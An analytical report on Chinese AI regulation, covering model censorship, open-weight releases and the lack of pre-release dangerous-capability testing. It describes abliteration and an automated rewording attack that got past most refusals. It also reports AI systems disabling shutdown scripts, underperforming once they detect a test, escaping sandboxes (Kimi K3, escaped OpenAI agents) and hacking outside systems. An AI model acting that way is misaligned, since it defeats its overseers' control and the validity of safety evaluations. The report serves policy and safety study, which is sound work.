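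*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Five Chinese chatbots, asked about false claims that Beijing promotes, failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time. But every question concerned such a claim, and the audit counted the statement that Taiwan is part of China as false. The figure is a useful warning about those subjects but weak evidence about ordinary use.

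Chinese models may increasingly be giving slanted answers instead of refusing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell while answers that advanced the official account became more common. Such an answer might describe the 1989 photograph of a man blocking tanks as a military parade. This slant is harder for users to notice than a refusal, because a fluent answer gives them no reason to question it or look elsewhere.

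The four Qwen models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and differed in size and design as well as age. The trend may not hold for Alibaba's flagship models. But it would suit a developer preparing for the filing, because the national standard limits how often a model may refuse acceptable questions about China's political system.

### Telling weights from filters

A developer can train a model to refuse, and every copy of the weights will then carry that behavior. It can also put a filter between the model and the user that blocks a question before it reaches the model or deletes an answer afterwards. The filter stays on the developer's servers and is not part of the weights.

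A researcher can test whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter on the hosted service by downloading the weights, running them on a private machine and asking this copy and the service the same questions. If the private copy refuses, the cause is in the weights. If only the service refuses, it has probably added a filter. If both refuse, the service may also have a filter, but this comparison cannot reveal it. Both must run the same version with the same instructions and settings, and the researcher has to ask each question several times because a model's answers vary.

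Some of the political slant is in the weights. CAISI found slant when it ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so DeepSeek's app cannot have caused it. Naseh and others found that DeepSeek-R1's political refusals persisted across languages and carried over to models trained on its output, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of model answers about Taiwan.

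There is also good evidence of filters separate from the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared two routes to Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions about company reports as "high risk". The model answered the same 20 when the researchers sent them through an outside service that passed them to Moonshot's servers. The model was presumably the same on both routes, so something on the direct route must have blocked the questions.

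Eight of the 20 concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned the Japanese video game company Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Such filters can therefore interrupt ordinary business work as well as political questions.

Consumer apps may restrict users further. Pan and Xu measured answers through APIs, but in manual tests they also found whole conversations shut down. Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

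A foreign company that runs downloaded weights avoids the developer's filters but still gets any behavior the developer trained into the model. China's domestic content rules can therefore affect users abroad, although the filing covers only services offered in mainland China. CAISI cautions in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that tests of downloaded weights may give different results from tests of the developer's API, especially on safeguards.

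### What outsiders can retrain

Anyone with the weights can also try to remove the restrictions. In one common method, called abliteration, an engineer compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusal, then erases that pattern from the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups edited DeepSeek-R1 so that it answered politically sensitive questions while largely keeping its benchmark performance.

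False answers are harder to remove than refusals. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. They chose questions that a Qwen model had often answered wrongly, so their results do not describe Qwen's answers in general. The models usually gave false or evasive replies but occasionally got the facts right, which means the facts were in the weights.

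Casademunt and colleagues then retrained the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, which was among the most reliable ways of getting truthful answers. Putting 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions into the prompt also helped, without any retraining. The strongest methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model, but no method removed every falsehood.

Even a user who cannot retrain a model can often get past its refusals. Liu and colleagues used an automated search that reworded each refused request up to 64 times. In preliminary results, the search got answers to 74.5 per cent of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English. A foreign company with skilled engineers can therefore undo much of the censorship in an open-weight model, though most users will probably run the model as they find it.

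### How much of this the review explains

Training data accounts for part of the difference. Chinese-language text contains a great deal of state media and much less of what the censors remove, and models from any country learn from it. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. In tests by Yang and colleagues, prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a state-aligned answer, and the effect appeared in all nine models, including the two non-Chinese ones. At triple the odds, a model that gives such answers 10 per cent of the time in English would give them 25 per cent of the time in Chinese.

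However, training data alone cannot explain why Chinese models refuse so much in English. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates depended less on the language of the question than on the model's country of origin. Using English prompts, Liu and colleagues found a 62-point gap in Chinese models' refusal rates between requests set in China and requests set abroad. American models also refused more when the setting was China, by 23 points. If those 23 points reflect something common to all developers, such as shared training data, about 39 points are specific to the Chinese models. This estimate is rough because the American models refused nothing in the foreign setting.

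Lack of knowledge or ability is an even weaker explanation. Qwen's occasional correct answers show that it had learned the facts. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of acting on them. Three of the four completed the task without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95 per cent of the merely critical requests as involving no mobilisation, a distinction their refusals had not followed.

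Pan and Xu tested whether general caution or weaker technology was the cause by examining 30 less sensitive questions separately. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain the larger gap on the more sensitive ones. The test is less persuasive in ruling out training data as a cause, because censorship leaves less Chinese text on the most sensitive subjects.

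ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's sample released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. But this is one model, and it came out of a university, which might explain the result just as well. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

An official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, gives more direct evidence that companies changed both training data and filters under official pressure. According to the account, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and another company improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. However, officials had an interest in making the campaign look successful, and they published no before-and-after measurements. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of using Claude to produce censorship-compliant answers to political questions, according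 to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. If true, this would suggest deliberate training, but the accusation comes from a competitor.

Companies decide how cautious to be, but their caution is hard to treat as a cause separate from the law. A developer risks punishment for one forbidden answer and loses little by refusing a harmless question, so it has good reason to refuse too much. This could explain why the models refuse more criticism than the social media censors removed, although spillover from ordinary safety training could have the same effect.

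The combined evidence makes it very likely that Chinese content rules cause a large part of the refusals. The share due to the filing itself is unknown, because developers also face older censorship laws and continuing supervision after launch, and none of these studies compares a model before and after officials reviewed it.

### Duties and enforcement after launch

Providers still have duties under the Interim Measures after launch. Article 14 requires a provider that finds unlawful output to stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model (for instance, through further training) and report to the authorities. If a user exploits the service for illegal activity, the provider must take action ranging from a warning to closing the account, keep records and report the activity.

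Since 1 September 2025, a separate regulation has required labels on AI-generated content. Services must put a visible or audible notice on content that could mislead the public and record its origin in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and tell users when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated.

These duties fit a hosted service much better than an open-weight model. Moonshot can retrain the model behind its chatbot, but it cannot correct the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded. The hosted service usually adds the labels, so someone running the weights abroad gets unlabelled output unless they add labels themselves.

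The CAC checks models itself as well as relying on companies' reports. Pan and Xu cite a finding by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. Campaigns add pressure for a few months at a time. The campaign in which BaiChuan changed its data sources ran from April to July 2025 and targeted the "abuse of AI technology".

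For penalties, Article 21 of the Measures refers to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A company can therefore be penalized after launch for how it handles users' data, even if its model's answers are acceptable. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the CAC can also order a product withdrawn. It does not need to go to court first.

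### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of relaying customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Anthropic called this illicit distillation, meaning that the companies used a stronger model's output without permission to improve their own models. It counted roughly 190 million exchanges between December 2025 and August 2026.

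Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of these, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12 million. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period without telling its users. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *סערה בסין* (2026) that some of the queries contained information about military facilities.

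The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported that the CAC had opened an inquiry, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Stan's summary adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026) that officials visited both companies' offices and asked executives and staff how serious the leak was. The officials reportedly feared that sensitive military, police and corporate data had reached an American company. These later stories relay The Information's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

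The choice of targets suggests the CAC cared mainly about data leaving China. If copying Claude had been its main concern, Alibaba would have been the obvious company to investigate. Chinese officials had also publicly rejected the accusation of copying. On 9 September, a day after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, the foreign ministry told Washington to stop making false accusations.

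Neither company had commented publicly by 22 September, and the CAC had not decided on any penalty. No outcome appears to have become public since. Each company released a new model in October despite the inquiry.

Pre-launch tests would probably not have caught this problem, because they check a model's answers and do not trace where a user's question is sent. If Anthropic's account is correct, some users of a Chinese chatbot were getting answers from a foreign model that the CAC had probably never reviewed. Someone running Kimi's weights on their own machine would not have faced this risk, since their questions would never have reached Moonshot.

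## Whether models are tested for dangerous capabilities before release

No published Chinese rule appears to require any authority to test, before a frontier model is released, whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or tends to escape human control. The content tests for the generative AI filing do not cover these dangers, which leaves only official guidance and the companies' own pledges. Officials may well test models privately, and a developer that needs their goodwill would be unlikely to refuse. If they do, they have not published their methods or results.

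### Duties, guidance and voluntary tests

The recently revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI. But according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety policy, it creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and the risks listed include "operational loss of control". The guidelines set no test that an agent must pass before launch. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

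CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published safety evaluations of 15 models in July 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which presumably leaves two in a worse category. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers usually cannot tell which models did badly. It recruits companies for the tests through an industry alliance, which suggests that taking part is voluntary. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on a separate state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. These are real problems but very different from weapons risks.

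In the frankest official comment, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a state research institute for cyberspace, presented the design of a system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The testing Wang called for was still missing from that system. Wang's admission deserves some weight, since Wang works for the regulator's own technical centre and had no obvious reason to understate its abilities.

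Mandatory standards could soon make capability tests a legal duty. At a 2026 meeting, members of the national working group on AI security standards heard about two projects for mandatory standards, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, described plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The reports gave no timetable.

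### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of these dangers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also published the first content tests, has issued it every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. In the first edition, TC260 would not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. In the second, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

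The second edition, from September 2025, was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). TC260 warned that defects in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. In response, it called only for a more thorough assessment of how flaws spread from base models. It was more concrete about weapons. It acknowledged that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material on them out of the training data. For loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and a one-click way to intervene in extreme situations.

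Removing dangerous training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model's weights are released, because the model cannot easily provide information that was not in its training data. A circuit breaker on the developer's own servers does not affect copies run elsewhere.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, gives open and closed models more balanced treatment. It criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. It also criticises open models, because users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards and nobody can push a fix to every copy. Version 3.0 adds a separate section on cyberattacks. TC260 expects that attackers will be able to launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may start an attack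 on its own.

Version 3.0 also lists behaviour already described in industry reports: models have disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and broken out of a test environment and hacked real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A regulator that took this seriously would need testers who can detect when a model is hiding its capabilities, and a bank of prepared questions is poorly suited to that.

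None of this binds a developer. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a longer version of the interview, includes the presenter's remark that the new edition specifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Such restrictions apply to whoever downloads the weights and don't require the developer to test anything before uploading them.

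Still, parts of the frameworks have become rules before. Four months after the first edition, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer note that some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. The passages on weapons and loss of control may also become rules, though content labels are much easier to standardise than a test of whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen.

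### Company pledges and what companies publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The commitments are voluntary, so companies can ignore them without breaking the law. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted the commitments.

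Public evidence of testing since then is sparse. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of these results were available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

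These figures don't fairly measure whether companies kept their commitments, because many of the 857 models came out before the commitments existed and a good number are probably minor variants that nobody would test separately. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. But even if the true rate for recent flagship models is several times higher, a foreign company choosing a Chinese model will usually find no safety results from its maker on launch day. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy, which sets extra conditions for the most capable weights, is more specific than anything in the framework, but it came two years after the commitments.

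### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Two foreign government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a test of Kimi K3's hacking ability four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of task they ran.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, scored 24 per cent. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never reached it in 41 tries, while the strongest models reached it 20 times on average.

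The second task, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the completion rate, and one success is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps and the failures at code execution are better evidence that K3 was behind.

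UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it a foothold. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise noisy behaviour and contained a deliberate route to the target. The tests were also preliminary and few, partly because of how K3 was hosted. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards made little difference because they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

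The assessment gives a rough idea of the risk Beijing accepted when it allowed the release of K3's weights. K3 was useful for attacking poorly protected organisations, but much less capable than what several American companies already had. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could eventually persuade Beijing to restrict open releases, but that the danger had evidently not reached that level. The test results fit this view, but they do not show that officials considered them, or any test results of their own, before Moonshot published the weights.

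Comparing K3 with closed American models also understates the risk in one respect, because no provider can cut off someone who has the weights. An attacker using a weaker model without supervision may do more damage than one using a stronger model that its provider monitors closely. The Straits Times reports that K3 got around a UK AISI testing sandbox in August, so the model's own behavior is now a concern as well as misuse.

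### How Mythos changed the discussion

Chinese officials' worry about AI's cyber capabilities grew around an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws and is available only to selected organisations. Two people familiar with the Commerce Ministry's meetings in June and July 2026 told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and the possibility that Washington could use it against China, according to The Straits Times. In August, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials were also considering a list of countermeasures and questioned why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*.

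The concern became public on 13 September, when the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The next day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, with the new passages on cyberattacks. The drafting must have begun well before the minister's article, but both reflect the same shift in attention toward cyber risks.

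Fear of Mythos could be a reason to build and release Chinese models as well as a reason to hold them back. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, concluded that China needs its own Mythos, which would also be good for 360's business. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But an official who believes that a hacking model is a weapon has a reason to stop Chinese companies from giving one away. So far the concern on record is mostly about what American models could do to China, and officials have said much less about the risks of letting anyone download Chinese weights.

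### A two-week delay

The clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back weights on safety grounds is GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay this way before.

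Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. The company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability developed faster than it had expected and that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If that held for the British and American version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score at least 48 per cent, well above K3. The test settings may differ, so this is only an indication that the reassuring part of the K3 assessment quickly went out of date.

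During the delay, vetted security partners evaluated the model, and Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for them. It then published the weights, which made these guardrails largely ineffective. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose for their most capable hacking models.

The two weeks could give defenders a head start. Alongside the model, Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, about nine per project. Volunteer maintainers would struggle to fix that many in two weeks, and users would still have to install the fixes.

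Nothing public suggests that an official ordered the delay or that a Chinese authority examined GLM-5.3 during it. No Chinese frontier developer has been documented permanently withholding a model on stated safety grounds. MiniMax plans to finish safety evaluations before it releases the M4 weights, which is a second, milder example of waiting. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a move to curb cyber offence in Kimi.

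### Could the content review do this job?

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has most of what it needs to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. There is a good case for this view. Officials already question models before launch and can make a company change them. Adding questions about pathogens or malware would require a revised standard but not a new agency. A new AI safety standards group might write that revision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the head of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the group and that its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute and the state's centre for security evaluation.

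Unlike the K3 assessment, however, the filing tests what a model will say rather than what it can do. A model could refuse every forbidden question in a content test and still work its way through a company network when the request looks like ordinary maintenance. The two kinds of test also need very different resources. A content test of 1,000 questions produces half a million tokens if answers average 500 tokens each. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt at The Last Ones, and needed a purpose-built network and specialists to interpret the results. Experience in judging answers about Xinjiang or Tiananmen is little preparation for running such a test.

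Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and Wang's comments a year later suggest that even routine tests of guardrails were still lacking. The sceptics therefore describe the present more accurately. But the optimists are right that once Chinese officials have a test they trust, they could quickly impose it on public-facing services. Officials would still need another legal basis to apply it to a lab that only uploads weights.

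## Official encouragement of open-weight releases

Official documents have encouraged open source since 2017, but none of the main ones requires a company to publish a model. Chinese law does not appear to require a lab to pass any safety test before it uploads a model's weights. Developers that open their weights usually have commercial reasons, and Alibaba has switched between open and closed flagship models within months.

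### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), traces official support for open-source AI back to at least 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan treated open source as a way for Chinese universities, companies and government to pool public data, infrastructure and talent, which does not require letting foreigners download the country's best models.

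The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and an action plan of July 2025 promote both open-source AI and every country's equal right to develop and use AI. Meinhardt and colleagues see an implied contrast with American export controls and closed models.

The most detailed text is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus opinions. It tells provincial governments and ministries to support open-source communities, make models, tools and datasets available, and develop "internationally influential open-source projects". It also calls for universities to be encouraged to count open-source work towards students' course credit and academics' records of achievement. A passage on global cooperation calls for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible.

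Officials have to take these opinions seriously because they come from their superiors, but private developers have no duty under them. Even for officials, the wording on open source is soft, mostly "support", "encourage" and "promote". The State Council sets numerical targets elsewhere in the document, such as an adoption rate above 70 per cent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but it sets no target or deadline for open source.

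DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, as a central orienting document for Chinese policy. The plan has only a few lines on open source, which promise a stronger open-source ecosystem at home and faster development of open-source technology and communities worldwide. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, so an official could cite it to support either publishing a model or inspecting it first.

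Xi (2026) gave open source its most prominent endorsement yet in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered in Shanghai on 17 July. He called the present a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing. His concrete offers to developing countries were 5,000 training places, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights.

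Near the end of the speech, Xi also called for better measures to prevent "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She doubts that it reflects the worry Western safety researchers have about misaligned systems. Although such speeches are not law, Samm Sacks notes in the same forum that companies interpret them as policy guidance and may benefit from following it.

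### What the state provides

The state has helped open-weight developers mostly by creating favourable conditions. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it trained a large pool of engineers, funded AI research and supported construction of computing infrastructure that developers could use. These measures help closed models as much as open ones.

An early 2024 MERICS brief describes more direct support in the form of subsidies that helped Chinese model developers, especially smaller ones, pay for computing. Beijing's city government ran a partnership plan in which selected companies and labs pooled resources. The city also opened some public datasets for training, and in return it expected capable companies to share computing power and technology.

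The government also backed Gitee, a Chinese platform for sharing code, and the machine-learning frameworks of Baidu and Huawei. MERICS explains this support as insurance against American export controls, which Chinese technologists and officials feared might one day cover open-source software. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that AtomGit and similar Chinese platforms now have more than 11 million registered users.

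At least one public body has built an open model itself. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Lab in 2018, and the lab built an open-source language model, PengCheng Mind, on Huawei's framework. Huawei also used the lab's computing network to help develop its PanGu models.

The amount of money supporting open weights in particular is unknown. Meinhardt and colleagues report that some local governments offer financial and policy support to AI organisations that work with open-source communities, but they give no sums. The AI Plus opinions call for more public funding and better use of government procurement for AI in general, but they give no figure and do not favour open models. The state fund that put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek did so by buying shares, after DeepSeek had published V4.

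Public bodies are also customers. By March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built local versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Agencies with confidential data want a model on their own servers, which open weights make easy. But DeepSeek could have supplied these customers through private installations without publishing its weights.

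### The record of open and closed releases

The leading Chinese models of the past two years show no uniform rule.

| Model | Date | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | MIT Licence |
| Top model of Qwen3.6 | First half of 2026 | Closed | Alibaba's API only |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Open | MIT Licence |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | Free to download |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | Moonshot's own licence |
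| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open | Alibaba's own licence |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | Alibaba's app and API |

The MIT Licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model with almost no conditions. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek published V4 under it on 24 April 2026. Z.ai had used the same licence for GLM-4.5 in 2025.

Moonshot and Alibaba attached conditions to their largest models. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if the company and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. A bank of any size could run K3 for its own staff without such an agreement. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

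In a blog post on the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max resembles Moonshot's but has a threshold of 50 million dollars, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The licence also covers sellers of general AI work assistants. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

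These conditions partly reverse an earlier trend. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese licences became looser between 2024 and 2025. For example, DeepSeek's V3 restricted large-scale commercial use, but R1, released a month later, did not. In 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba still released their model files for free but reserved a share of the hosting business.

Alibaba has switched between open and closed releases most often. Qwen3.8-Max was its first open Max model. Alibaba unveiled it on 2 August and published the weights within a week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Its next flagship, in November, was closed again. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed.

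### Why companies give weights away

In a November 2025 interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Z.ai's Li Zixuan said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that the success of DeepSeek-R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by opening a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships.

Li also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Open weights solve this problem for customers who do not want to send data to a Chinese server. Z.ai gains users it could not otherwise have had, even if it earns nothing from them directly.

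Fame also helps a start-up raise money and recruit. Webster thinks other Chinese start-ups learned this from the attention DeepSeek received. Meinhardt and colleagues add that many researchers want their work to be public anyway, because it earns them standing among their peers abroad.

A shortage of chips gives developers another reason to publish their models' weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. They also report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least 350 billion dollars on AI in 2025, against less than 40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. A company with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and answering customers' requests. If it publishes the weights, other companies can answer the requests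 on their own chips.

Moonshot's decisions in July 2026 fit this explanation closely. It had too little computing power to accept new K3 subscribers, and its licence let it earn money from companies with spare servers. The technology blog Interconnected concludes that Moonshot almost certainly needed other providers to meet demand. On the day the weights were released, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens.

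Alibaba's position is different because it owns China's leading cloud business. It has more servers for its own customers, and people who come for Qwen may also buy storage or databases. Webster considers this the most likely reason Alibaba kept the top Qwen3.6 model closed. Cheung and Wang note that in January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute within the company, in which the technical team wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue.

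Chinese chipmakers also benefit from open weights, since they can tune their products to a model that anyone can inspect. Liang said that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, though it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But a developer can help chipmakers without publishing anything. DeepSeek worked with Huawei and Cambricon to prepare V4 for their chips and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Publication mostly helps smaller chipmakers without such partnerships.

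### Whether policy causes the releases

Several companies opened their models at times that do not match the government's requests, which suggests that official encouragement was not the main cause. Z.ai's flagship was still closed seven years after the 2017 plan. Baidu opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, two months before the AI Plus opinions, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models. Both companies opened their models after DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open model could win.

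DeepSeek itself seems to have had little or no direct state support at that stage, and the government appears to have embraced its success without having planned it. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 had made the company well known.

The timing of two releases in 2026 is more ambiguous, and officials may have encouraged either one. DigiChina describes Moonshot's launch of K3 as "seemingly coordinated" with the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, but any company would like to launch a product during the country's biggest AI event. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max about three weeks after the speech, but Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* attributes Alibaba's decision to the market share that rivals had won with cheap open models.

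Differences between companies are better evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot heard the same speech and operate under the same plans, but they made different choices that match their businesses. The company with the fewest servers had the most to gain from letting others host its model. Policy probably makes companies feel safe publishing weights, while commercial interest explains why a particular company does so.

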